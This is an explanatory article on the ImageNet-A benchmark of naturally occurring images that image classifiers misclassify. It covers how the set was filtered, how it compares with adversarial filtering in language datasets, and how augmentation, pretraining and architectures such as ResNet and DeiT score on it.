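# ImageNet-A: natural adversarial examples and why standard image classifiers get them wrong

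## What is ImageNet-A?

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photographs for testing image classifiers, which are programs that name the main object in a picture. ResNet-50, one of the most widely used classifiers, labels a fox squirrel in one photograph a sea lion and a dragonfly in another a manhole cover, both with 99% confidence. Nobody altered either photograph to cause the error.

Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, Kevin Zhao of the University of Washington and Steven Basart of the University of Chicago introduced ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They first posted the paper in July 2019 and published it in June 2021 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. Roughly, they downloaded many photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and kept only those that ResNet-50 misclassified. Standard classifiers that score about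 90% or more on the usual test images of the same 200 classes score around 2% on ImageNet-A, while Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy at about 90%. A companion set, ImageNet-O, tests whether a classifier gives low confidence, as it should, to pictures of things outside the classes it has learned.

### The classifiers and their usual test

ImageNet-1K is the standard dataset for training and comparing image classifiers. It has about 1.28 million photographs for training a network and 50,000 validation photographs for testing it. Each photograph has one of 1,000 labels, such as "goldfinch" or "golf cart".

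ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network with 50 layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture, and each filter responds strongly wherever the pixels under it match its pattern. Early layers respond to things like edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, such as fur or the rim of a wheel. Training sets the numbers in the filters, adjusting them over many passes through the labelled photographs until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels. This procedure doesn't specify which patterns the network should use, so it can use any pattern that helps predict the label.

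The last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score for class $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a toy classifier with three classes gives scores of 7 for sea lion, 2 for fox squirrel and 1 for lynx. The formula converts these to probabilities of 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%. The "confidence" in the squirrel example is the largest of these probabilities. They always add up to one, so the network cannot output "none of these", and a figure of 99% only reflects how far the top score leads the others. The formula does not take into account how often the network is right.

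Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier scores the labelled class highest. With 200 classes, random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so an accuracy of 2% is not much better.

Before a network classifies a photograph, software has to fit the image to the network's input, usually a square of 224 by 224 pixels. Normally it does this with a centre crop, which shrinks the picture and then keeps only the middle square. This cuts off whatever was near the edges, and an object that was small in the original frame stays small.

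### What the set was meant to test

Validation accuracy measures how well a network handles new pictures of the kind it trained on. Pictures outside the benchmark may be of another kind, a difference researchers call a distribution shift. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-A with the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of the features that a fixed network extracts from two collections of images. Similar collections have a distance near zero. ImageNet's validation and test images are about 0.99 apart, whereas ImageNet-A and the validation images are 50.40 apart. ImageNet-A's photographs come from different websites than ImageNet's and have also been filtered, and the distance doesn't separate the effects of the two.

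In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models on synthetic and natural distribution shifts. They called a shift synthetic if someone created it by modifying existing images, for instance by adding noise or simulated fog, and natural if the test uses only unmodified images. ImageNet-A is natural by this definition, but they put it in its own category, "adversarially filtered shifts", to see whether choosing images that a model misclassifies leads to qualitatively different results. The natural test sets they compared it with include ImageNetV2, which researchers built by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could.

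Hendrycks and colleagues thought the usual test was too easy, so they chose images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. ImageNet's photographs tend to be simple, clear and close up, and a network can get many of them right by a shortcut. The researchers give the example of cows, which mostly stand on green pasture in photographs, so a network could answer "cow" largely because of the grass. A feature like the grass, which predicts the label in the training data without being part of the object, is a spurious cue. Removing every picture that a ResNet-50 gets right also removes the easy pictures of cows on grass, so the remaining pictures should show how well a network recognises things when the cue no longer helps.

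The filter is meant to remove pictures that a network can classify from spurious cues, but it removes every picture the network classifies correctly, including those it recognizes from real features such as an animal's horns and hooves. It also keeps misclassified pictures whether or not a spurious cue contributed to the error.

### How an unedited photograph can be adversarial

The word "adversarial" comes from research on attacks. In the usual experiment the attacker receives a photograph $x$ with true label $y$, one that the network classifies correctly, and looks for a small change $\delta$ that spoils the answer:

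$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The constraint $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$ keeps the change small. With $p = \infty$, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, and with $p = 2$, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes. The attacker solves the problem approximately by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss. One well-known method takes a single step in that direction. Another takes many small steps and brings the picture back within the limit after each. In one test, Taori and colleagues let no pixel change by more than 2 on a scale of 255. To a person, the altered picture typically looks the same as the original.

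Security researchers call such rules a threat model. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the $\ell_p$ threat model, the attacker wants a wrong label, often knows every weight in the network, and can change pixels as long as the $\ell_p$ norm of the change stays within the limit.

ImageNet-A consists of natural adversarial examples, which are unmodified photographs selected because they make a classifier err. As in an untargeted adversarial attack, any wrong label will do. But the attacker can only choose which photographs to submit, without changing any pixels. This requires the network's output for each candidate photograph, but not its gradients or any access to its internals.

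*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) was a close forerunner of the idea. It proposed a contest in which defenders submit a classifier that tells birds from bicycles, and attackers submit any picture that unambiguously shows one or the other. A defence fails if its classifier makes a single confident mistake. The paper lists "simple guess-and-check", or trying inputs that seem likely to go wrong, among the known ways to find such mistakes. ImageNet-A was built in much the same way, using images from photo-sharing sites.

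Brown and colleagues also calculated how few of all possible pictures the $\ell_p$ rules cover. Suppose a picture has 229 by 229 pixels, each with 256 possible values, and the attacker may change each pixel's value by up to 16 in either direction. The attacker can then use about an eighth of the values at each of the 52,441 pixels, and so can turn any one photograph into at most about one in $8^{52{,}441}$ of all possible pictures. This comparison makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, since nearly all possible pictures are meaningless static. Still, if the original photograph shows a squirrel, the limit also excludes every other photograph of a squirrel.

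Under the $\ell_p$ limit, an altered picture keeps the label of the original, because a tiny change cannot turn a squirrel into a sea lion. Without that limit, an attacker may submit a picture that has no original, so people must look at each picture and decide what it shows. Brown and colleagues planned to have at least three people judge every submission and to reject it if any of them was unsure. For ImageNet-A, graduate students reviewed the images by hand, and a classifier's "error" is a real one only if the label they approved is correct.

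Hendrycks and colleagues have changed the terms they use for ImageNet-A over the years, but the dataset's download page still gives their early definition of the images as ["real-world, unmodified, and naturally occurring"](Hendrycks and colleagues).

An early version of the paper compared the images with perturbation attacks. It reported that classifiers did worse on ImageNet-A than specially hardened networks did on typical $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and concluded that natural adversarial examples were in some sense the harder problem. The 2021 paper keeps the title but mostly calls the images "adversarially filtered", a term from language research, where people had begun removing test questions that a model could answer from simple cues. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), a later text from the dataset's makers, also introduces them as "adversarially filtered examples". The newer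 term describes how the test was built and doesn't imply an attack.

### Is selection an attack?

Some definitions of "adversarial example" exclude the images in ImageNet-A. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines one in its glossary as "a modified testing sample" that makes a model misbehave, and the photographs in ImageNet-A are unmodified. A more basic objection is that every classifier with less than perfect accuracy gets some photographs wrong, and anyone with enough photographs and patience can collect them. If a collection of errors counts as an attack, it is hard to see what "adversarial" means beyond "misclassified".

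The best reply came a year before the dataset, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which adopts a definition of an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer and colleagues take this to mean that an input is adversarial because of who supplied it, and that the input itself need not be special. Real attackers seldom make invisible changes. Spammers, for example, build their images from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need a change that people could not detect, and found no compelling case.

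They also describe a "test set attack", in which the adversary changes nothing and hopes that the next ordinary picture is one the model gets wrong. This works against any model with a non-zero error rate. Their example is a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. People posted its mistakes on Twitter, including some on ordinary objects such as a granola bar or a traffic cone, presumably without knowing anything about the network inside. They also imagine finding such pictures by searching a large set of web images for a model's errors, which is more or less what Hendrycks and colleagues went on to do.

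The reply seems right for ResNet-50. Someone searched for pictures that network gets wrong and presented them to it, and a person trying to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter could do the same. The reply is weaker for every other classifier. Gilmer and colleagues stress that it matters who moves first, because a defender who builds the model after the attacker has committed to a procedure can collect examples of what the procedure produces and train on them. ImageNet-A's photographs were selected once, against two ResNet-50 networks, and then published, so a classifier built later faces a fixed collection of photographs that gave an older network trouble.

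Images chosen for ImageNet-A because one model misclassified them are often misclassified by other models too, which is called transfer. Hendrycks and colleagues note that most $\ell_p$ adversarial examples transfer only within a family of similar networks, while their photographs transferred to every family they tested. The label "adversarial" is therefore defensible, but ImageNet-A does not measure the worst an attacker could do to a given model. An accuracy of 2% on ImageNet-A also does not mean that a classifier gets 98% of the photographs on Flickr wrong.

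### What the failures are supposed to show

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the errors to networks relying too heavily on colour, texture and background, and applying some labels too broadly, such as calling thin radiating lines a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders). They argue that the networks learned artefacts of ImageNet, patterns that hold in its photographs but fail elsewhere, and that ImageNet-A exposes these artefacts by removing the pictures in which they work.

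A competing explanation is that the networks generalise weakly, which could cause the errors without any particular artefact. They may have learned roughly the right features for a dragonfly, but not well enough to recognise one at an odd angle, in a cluttered scene or in a small corner of the frame.

The two accounts lead to different predictions about the dragonfly that ResNet-50 classifies as a manhole cover. If the background caused the error, the network should classify the dragonfly correctly once it is cut out and placed on plain white. If the network has learned too narrow a range of dragonfly appearances, the error should persist on the white background, and it should become rarer as networks improve in general, even if nobody removes a cue from the training data. Each account can be correct for different photographs in the set. ImageNet-A includes only photographs that ResNet-50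 got wrong, so that network's near-total failure on them was guaranteed whichever account is correct.

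## How were the images found and filtered?

ResNet-50 classifies most photographs of common things correctly, so Hendrycks and colleagues had to collect far more than they would use. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, downloaded pictures that people had tagged with those classes, and discarded the ones that two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly. Graduate students then picked the final 7,500 by eye.

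### Choosing 200 classes

Hendrycks and colleagues looked for classes that are fairly easy to tell apart, because they wanted errors that anyone would consider egregious, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. Some ImageNet-1K classes are too similar for this. The dataset has more than a hundred dog breeds, and a network that mistakes a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier makes the same error most people would.

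ImageNet-A leaves out the classes "snow leopard" because it is rare, "iPod" because iPods have changed a lot since 2012, "spiral" because it is abstract, and "valley" because valleys often appear in the background of photographs. The selection was also meant to avoid overlapping classes, such as "honeycomb", "bee", "bee house" and "bee eater", or "sink", "medicine cabinet", "pill bottle" and "band-aid". A bathroom photograph could show both a sink and a medicine cabinet, and a network that named the wrong one would still have named something in the picture.

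Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues print two lists of 200 classes in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, but only one fits this description, since the other includes "snow leopard". The list that fits has 75 animals, five of them dogs. It keeps "bee" but none of the other classes in that group, which is enough to remove the overlap. But someone who doesn't know lizards could still easily confuse its "common iguana" with its "agama", and "cliff" seems about as likely to be a backdrop as "valley". *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), which covers 962 models, reports that errors from overlapping classes are rare on ImageNet-A, though they become more frequent as models get more accurate.

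### Collecting the candidates

For animals, the researchers could use iNaturalist, where people have posted and labelled millions of wildlife photographs. Flickr has even more pictures of objects, which its users tag. In an early version of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they relied on these labels and tags because a search engine may use a convolutional network to rank its image results. If that network fails to recognise a dragonfly, the picture ranks low, and the researchers never see the kind of picture they are looking for. However, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* also lists the search engine DuckDuckGo as a source, so this precaution may not cover the whole set.

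ImageNet's own test images would have been too few, because some classes would have had none left after the first round of filtering, according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*. This is plausible, because when Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran a simplified version of the filter on 9,766 ImageNet validation photographs of the 200 classes, only 223 passed, or about one per class.

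The choice of websites probably affected which kinds of pictures ended up in the set. A naturalist may post a distant or half-hidden dragonfly just to record the sighting, whereas ImageNet's photographs tend to be close-ups. Tags can also be wrong. If someone tags a damselfly as a dragonfly, a network that doesn't classify it as a dragonfly appears to have made an error, and the photograph can pass the filter. The students had to catch such cases afterwards, and they missed some.

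### The filter

Both filter models are ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one further on the 200 classes alone. They left the other unchanged but used only its scores for those 200 classes, out of 1,000. The two networks are about equally accurate on ordinary photographs of these classes. They used both so that the selection would not depend on a single model.

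Ignoring 800 of the scores makes the filter harder to pass because it raises the true class's probability. Suppose a network gives 10% to the true class, 30% to the other 199 retained classes combined, and 60% to the 800 ignored classes. Without the 800, softmax spreads the full 100% over the 200 retained classes in the same proportions, so the true class gets 0.10/0.40, or 25%.

Each network classifies ten crops of the photograph, which in the usual version of this procedure are the four corners, the centre and a mirror image of each. One correct answer is enough to remove the photograph, so a picture is less likely to pass merely because the centre crop cut off part of the animal. The networks must also give the true class a probability of no more than 15%. Here the researchers were following untargeted adversarial attacks, which aim for errors where the network has little confidence in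 the right answer. The whole rule looks like this:

```
for each photograph x with tag y:
    for each of the two ResNet-50 networks:
        for each of the ten crops of x:
            p = the network's probabilities for the 200 classes
            if the most probable class is y:  drop x
            if p[y] > 0.15:                   drop x
    if nothing has dropped x:  keep it as a candidate
```

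Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify whether the 15% limit applies to each crop or to an average over the ten. The version above applies it to each crop, as Guo does.

Each condition removes some photographs that the other would keep. If a network gives "marmot" 45% and the true class, "fox squirrel", 40%, the answer is only narrowly wrong, and the 15% limit removes the photograph. If the network spreads its probabilities so thinly that "fox squirrel" ranks first with 12%, the photograph is within the limit and is removed only because the answer is correct.

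Guo measured how much each part of the rule matters by switching parts off. The test used a single ResNet-50 with ten crops, and it left out the fine-tuned network and everything that happened after the filter. These are the numbers of photographs that passed, out of 9,766:

| Classes the network can choose from | Without the 15% limit | With the 15% limit |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 989 (10.1%) | 676 (6.9%) |
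| Only the 200 | 327 (3.3%) | 223 (2.3%) |

The 15% limit removes about a third of the photographs that would otherwise pass, and restricting the answers to 200 classes removes about two thirds. Guo attributes the larger effect to the network confusing objects with the other 800 classes, which it can't do once those answers are excluded. Many of these confusions were presumably the mild errors that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to avoid, such as naming a closely related breed.

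### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Some mistakes are much more common than others. ResNet-50 confuses Persian cats with lynxes so often that such pairs could have filled much of the set. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore allowed each confusion, meaning each combination of a true class and a wrong answer, to appear at most 15 times on the shortlist that they gave to the reviewers. They give the numbers for one class, the dragonfly:

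| Stage | Photographs left | Share of previous stage | Share of all downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | | 100% |
| After the basic ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| On the shortlist | 1,452 | 16.3% | 1.8% |
| Chosen by hand | 80 | 5.5% | 0.1% |

The first stage removes about 89% of the downloads, mostly because a network recognised the dragonfly in at least one crop, so ResNet-50 is not generally bad at dragonflies. The remaining 11% is still much more than the 2.3% of ImageNet photographs that passed Guo's version, even though the original filter used two networks and should have been stricter. Dragonflies may be an unusually hard class, but iNaturalist's photographs could also be harder than ImageNet's or have less reliable labels.

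If each photograph counts towards one confusion, with at most 15 photographs per confusion, the 1,452 shortlisted photographs must include at least 97 different wrong answers, almost half of the 199 possible. The cap was meant to produce this variety, but it also means that the set can't be used to measure how common a given mistake is, because an error that occurred 15 times among the dragonflies can take up as much of the shortlist as one that occurred 2,000 times.

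### What the students decided

In the last and slowest step, graduate students labelled the photographs by hand over several months, sometimes looking at more than 1,000 pictures for a single class. They first memorised the classes, because many ImageNet test images contain objects from more than one class, which the usual annotation methods don't reliably catch. A photograph had to be "high-quality", which *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* defines as showing a single, recognisable instance of the class.

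Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have chosen hundreds more dragonflies from the same shortlist, so this requirement doesn't explain why these 80 are in the set. They give no rule for choosing among the photographs that met it. The reviewers may have preferred pictures where the dragonfly is obvious to a person, which would make the networks' errors look worse, or, if they could see the networks' answers, pictures with an especially absurd wrong answer. A small but noticeable share of the set is out of focus, foggy or otherwise distorted, so they didn't choose only clear pictures.

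People also set the two limits of 15, apparently by picking a round number. Guo's figures suggest that the probability limit could have been somewhat looser or tighter without changing the character of the set. The manual selection is harder to assess because nobody put photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly through the same review for comparison. A model's score on ImageNet-A therefore combines the effects of the new sources, the filter and the students' taste.

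### The 90% estimate for people

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate their graduate students' accuracy at about 90%, but they don't describe the test or say how many photographs the students classified. The 200 classes include "lycaenid" (a family of small butterflies) and "leafhopper", which many people could not name without practice. The students who reviewed the photographs had memorised the classes, so other people might well score lower.

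*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes a more careful test on a variant of the dataset called ImageNet-A-Plus. Two annotators who had never seen ImageNet-A studied 600 ordinary training photographs, three for each class. They had to score at least 90% on 200 ordinary validation photographs before starting the test, and they could look back at the training photographs throughout. If the graduate students behind the original 90% estimate classified photographs they had helped select, they had an advantage over these annotators, and their estimate may be too high.

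The 90% figure probably also overstates human accuracy, because the students kept only photographs in which they could recognise the object. The filtering therefore favoured images that people recognise and ResNet-50 misclassifies, so the gap between 90% and 2% would be smaller on the full collection of downloads.

A later volunteer found the photographs less clear than the students did. Guo asked the volunteer to judge whether the labels of 200 ImageNet-A photographs were correct, and the volunteer answered "unclear" for 60 of them. The same person was unsure about only one of 30 ordinary ImageNet photographs, but Guo had picked those because earlier annotators agreed on them. The 60 unclear answers are hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 90%, but the two tasks are different. Someone who has to name a class can guess correctly from a poor view, while the volunteer was free not to decide.

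### How far the photographs are from ImageNet

The Fréchet Inception distance, which put ImageNet-A about 50 away from ImageNet's validation images, works on features. Researchers developed it in 2017 to judge computer-generated images. They pass both collections of images through Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and record the roughly 2,000 numbers that it computes for each image just before its final scores. They then summarise each collection by the average of each number, $\mu$, and by a table $\Sigma$ of how the numbers vary and vary together. The distance is

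$$d = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

With only one feature, this reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the feature averages 3 in one collection and 5 in the other, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5.

Hendrycks and colleagues also measured ImageNet-A against ImageNet's test images and got almost the same figure, 50.25. ImageNet's own two sets are only about 1 apart, so ImageNet-A is clearly not just another sample of ImageNet photographs. But the distance could have causes besides unusual scenes. A different mix of classes increases it, and estimates from small collections tend to be too high. More importantly, Inception was also trained on ImageNet. If it misclassifies a dragonfly the way ResNet-50 does, its features for that photograph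 will be unusual for a dragonfly, so the distance may partly measure the errors it is supposed to help explain.

### Filtering in language datasets

*SWAG* (2018), a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, introduced adversarial filtering about a year before ImageNet-A to remove accidental patterns that let models find the right answer too easily. Its successor, *HellaSwag* (2019), contains questions about how a described scene continues. It was built by repeatedly training a new classifier and replacing the wrong endings that the classifier could easily spot with more convincing ones.

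AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, is closer to the method behind ImageNet-A because it only deletes questions. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues introduced it in *WinoGrande* (2019) for puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In the classic example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the reader has to work out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase.

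WinoGrande used RoBERTa, a language model, to turn each of about 47,000 puzzles into a list of numbers. In each round, the filtering algorithm trained 64 linear classifiers, which can only add up weighted features, on random samples of 10,000 puzzles. Each classifier then predicted the answers to the puzzles it had not trained on, and a puzzle's score was the share of these predictions that were correct. The algorithm deleted the 500 highest-scoring puzzles, provided they scored at least 0.75, then began another round. It stopped when fewer than 500 puzzles reached that score, leaving 12,282.

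A linear classifier this simple can hardly reason about trophies and suitcases, so a puzzle it keeps solving probably contains a giveaway. In one pair AFLite flagged, a monkey loved to play with balls but ignored some blocks "because he found them exciting". Both "loved" and "exciting" are positive, so a model can link "exciting" to the balls without understanding the sentence. People score 94% on WinoGrande, while the best models of 2019 scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many puzzles they had trained on.

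Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to larger datasets, including SNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A version of RoBERTa that saw only one of the two sentences still got 72.0% right, which shows that one sentence often contains clues to the answer. AFLite cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000. On the filtered data, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5% for the one-sentence model, from 92.6% to 62.6% for the full model and from 88.1% to 77.8% for people. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also delete items that are genuinely easy.

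AFLite removes only the most predictable items, so it keeps many that a good model answers correctly. The ImageNet-A filter keeps a photograph only if two networks fail on every crop. AFLite therefore lowers accuracy less. When Le Bras and colleagues used it to reduce ImageNet to its least predictable 40%, the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a strong classifier of the time, fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. Standard networks score about 2% on ImageNet-A.

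*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* also says that errors on ImageNet-A transfer to weaker models, but errors on AFLite-filtered data do not. The SNLI results don't really support this. BERT, an older and weaker language model, scored 57.0% on the data that AFLite had filtered with RoBERTa's features, which is lower than RoBERTa's own score.

The language datasets also had a direct check on whether the filter removed shortcuts, since a model that sees only half of the question should do worse after filtering. ImageNet-A has no such check, but Le Bras and colleagues ran an experiment that comes fairly close. If networks fail on ImageNet-A because they learned from too many predictable photographs, training without those photographs should help. EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A after training on the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite kept, compared with 8.5% after training on a random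 40%. It scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, including the predictable photographs.

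## How badly did standard networks do, and what failed to help?

EfficientNet-B7's 20.6% was a high score for its time. Hendrycks and colleagues list ImageNet-A accuracy for 27 networks, and 21 of them score below 10%. They also tried several popular ways of making a ResNet-50 more robust, but most raised its accuracy by only a few percentage points.

### How the test works

ImageNet-A's labels keep their ImageNet-1K numbers, according to the documentation of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. The predictions of a network trained on ImageNet-1K therefore have to be restricted to ImageNet-A's 200 classes for the test, as they were for the filter. If the network scores "damselfly" highest for a dragonfly and "dragonfly" second, the answer counts as correct, because "damselfly" isn't one of the 200 classes. Skipping this step can only lower a network's accuracy.

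A network with 2% accuracy gets 150 of the 7,500 photographs right, compared with about 38 for random guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the networks' scores with the 90% or more that networks usually reach on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Comparing them with accuracy on all of ImageNet would understate the drop, because many of the other classes are harder to tell apart and a ResNet-50 gets only about 77% there.

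### The original scores

These are some of the results from the 2021 paper, with the year in which each design first appeared:

| Network | Year of design | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1.77% |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 2.63% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2015 | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 6.05% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | 2.16% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d) | 2016 | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | 2019 | 22.4% |
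| DeiT-base | 2020 | 28.2% |

ResNet-50 barely beats AlexNet on ImageNet-A, although it is far more accurate on ordinary photographs. The comparison is unfair to ResNet-50, because the filter kept photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Because the filter networks score close to zero by design, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 for the table. It recognised only about 160 of the photographs, so the errors aren't specific to the weights of the two filter networks. VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 weren't used for filtering and still scored below 3%.

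### Training on altered pictures

Data augmentation means altering the training photographs so that a network sees more variety than the dataset contains. Hendrycks and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks that differed in how their training pictures were altered:

| Method | What it does during training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | adds small changes that raise the loss, as an attacker would | 1.68% |
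| Baseline | none of these methods | 2.17% |
| Style transfer | repaints photographs with textures from works of art | 2.30% |
| AugMix | blends several altered copies of one photograph | 3.8% |
| Cutout | covers a random part of the photograph | 4.4% |
| MoEx | swaps the average and spread of internal features between two photographs | 5.5% |
| Mixup | blends two photographs and their labels | 6.6% |
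| CutMix | pastes part of one photograph into another | 7.3% |

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes in the pixels. It didn't help here, so that sensitivity probably doesn't cause the errors on ImageNet-A. But accuracy may have dropped to 1.68% just because the network got worse at recognising things in general. In *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.3% to 57.8%.

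The style transfer result is more surprising, because Hendrycks and colleagues blame many of the errors on texture. Repainting can make a squirrel's fur look like brushstrokes, which gives the network a reason to learn shapes. Yet training on repainted images raised accuracy by only 0.13 points, or about ten photographs. This counts against texture as the main cause, although the network may have learned to use shape in paintings while still relying on texture in photographs. The background could also still be a cause, because a repainted scene keeps its layout and outlines, so the network can still learn that certain objects appear in certain scenes.

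Mixup works by simple averaging. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two training photographs with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, the network trains on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, Mixup blends 70% of a squirrel photograph with 30% of a sea lion photograph, and the target is 70% "fox squirrel" and 30% "sea lion". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into the other and splits the label according to the area each one covers.

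The three best methods all combine two photographs. This could help by showing objects with surroundings from another photograph, which would make the background a less reliable cue. It also makes the training set harder to memorise, which tends to improve a network whatever mistakes it makes. The gains therefore fit both explanations of the networks' errors, ImageNet's artefacts and weak generalisation.

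Combining the methods doesn't add their gains together. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) started with a ResNet-50 that scored 3.3%. Mixup and RandAug, which applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts, raised this to 6.3%. Adding CutMix lowered it to 5.5%. HyperAI, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 8.4% for a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix and MoEx.

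Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some of these methods, including style transfer, had greatly improved accuracy on synthetic shifts such as added noise or blur. A method that helps with artificially degraded images can evidently do almost nothing for unusual photographs.

### Training on more pictures

All the networks so far had trained only on ImageNet-1K, which might explain why they make the same mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by first training a ResNet-50 on Places365, a large collection of scenes such as kitchens and harbours. Earlier research had found that networks trained on Places365 develop more filters for objects and fewer for textures. After training on ImageNet-1K as well, the network scored 1.56%, below the baseline. Starting from different features wasn't enough, though the second round of training may have overwritten much of what the network learned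 from Places365.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million photographs in roughly 21,000 classes, helped more than any of the augmentation methods. A ResNet-50 trained on it before ImageNet-1K scored 11.41%, a gain of 9.24 points, but this took about ten times as much data. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra photographs from that of the extra classes. Distinguishing 21,000 classes instead of 1,000 may require finer features, even with the same number of photographs.

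Hendrycks and colleagues also tried training on ImageNet-A itself, fine-tuning the baseline ResNet-50 on 80% of the set and testing it on the remaining 20%. Its top-1 accuracy was below 2%. Its top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring ones, was below 5%. Random guessing would get a top-5 accuracy of 2.5%.

If all the photographs shared some simple peculiarity, such as a website's typical image quality, 6,000 examples would probably have been enough for the network to adapt to it. The result also suggests that ImageNet-A has no easy shortcuts of its own, because a network could have learned them in training and used them on the rest of the set. It is weaker evidence on whether hard photographs are useful for training in general, because there were only about 30 for each class, compared with about 1,280 in ImageNet-1K, and Hendrycks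 and colleagues give few details of the fine-tuning.

### Changing the network

Larger networks did better. Going from 50 layers to 152 raised ResNet's accuracy from 2.17% to 6.05%. Adding Squeeze-and-Excitation, which uses a summary of the whole image to strengthen some features and weaken others, to the 50-layer version raised its accuracy to 6.17%. ResNeXt, which splits its convolutions into parallel groups, scored 4.81% with 50 layers.

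Res2Net helped much more. It divides the features in each block of layers into groups and passes the result from one group to the next, so a single block can respond to patterns of several sizes. The 50-layer version scored 14.59%, higher than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-21K.

DeiT is a vision transformer with no convolutional blocks. It cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates each patch with a weighted mixture of information from all the others. Even the first layer can therefore combine information from a patch of wing and a patch of body at the other end of the picture, while a convolutional network has to pass that information through many layers. DeiT-small scored 19.1%, and DeiT-base, which is about four times as large, scored 28.2%.

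Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were a promising path to robustness, and that some architectural changes helped far more than augmentation or ten times the data. However, they noted that DeiT was trained with Mixup. DeiT-small beat Res2Net-50, which has a similar number of parameters, by 4.5 points. Mixup had raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.4 points, so it might account for all of DeiT-small's lead.

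### Was it really the architecture?

Bai and colleagues compared the two kinds of network under more equal conditions. They trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-small for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and got almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 76.9% and 76.8%. On ImageNet-A, the ResNet scored 3.2% and the DeiT 12.2%. The ResNet's score rose to 4.5% with DeiT's training recipe and to 6.3% with the best recipe they found for it, which closed only about a third of the gap.

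Bai and colleagues also tried distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's probabilities. A ResNet-50 with DeiT-small as its teacher scored only 5.2%, while a DeiT-small with a ResNet as its teacher scored 10.9%, more than twice its teacher's score. They take this as evidence that DeiT's advantage comes from its architecture, since the student's architecture affected the score more than the teacher did.

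The gap is much smaller in their longer training runs, which used the full DeiT recipe for 300 epochs:

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2% | 17.6% |
| DeiT-small | 79.9% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1% | 23.8% |
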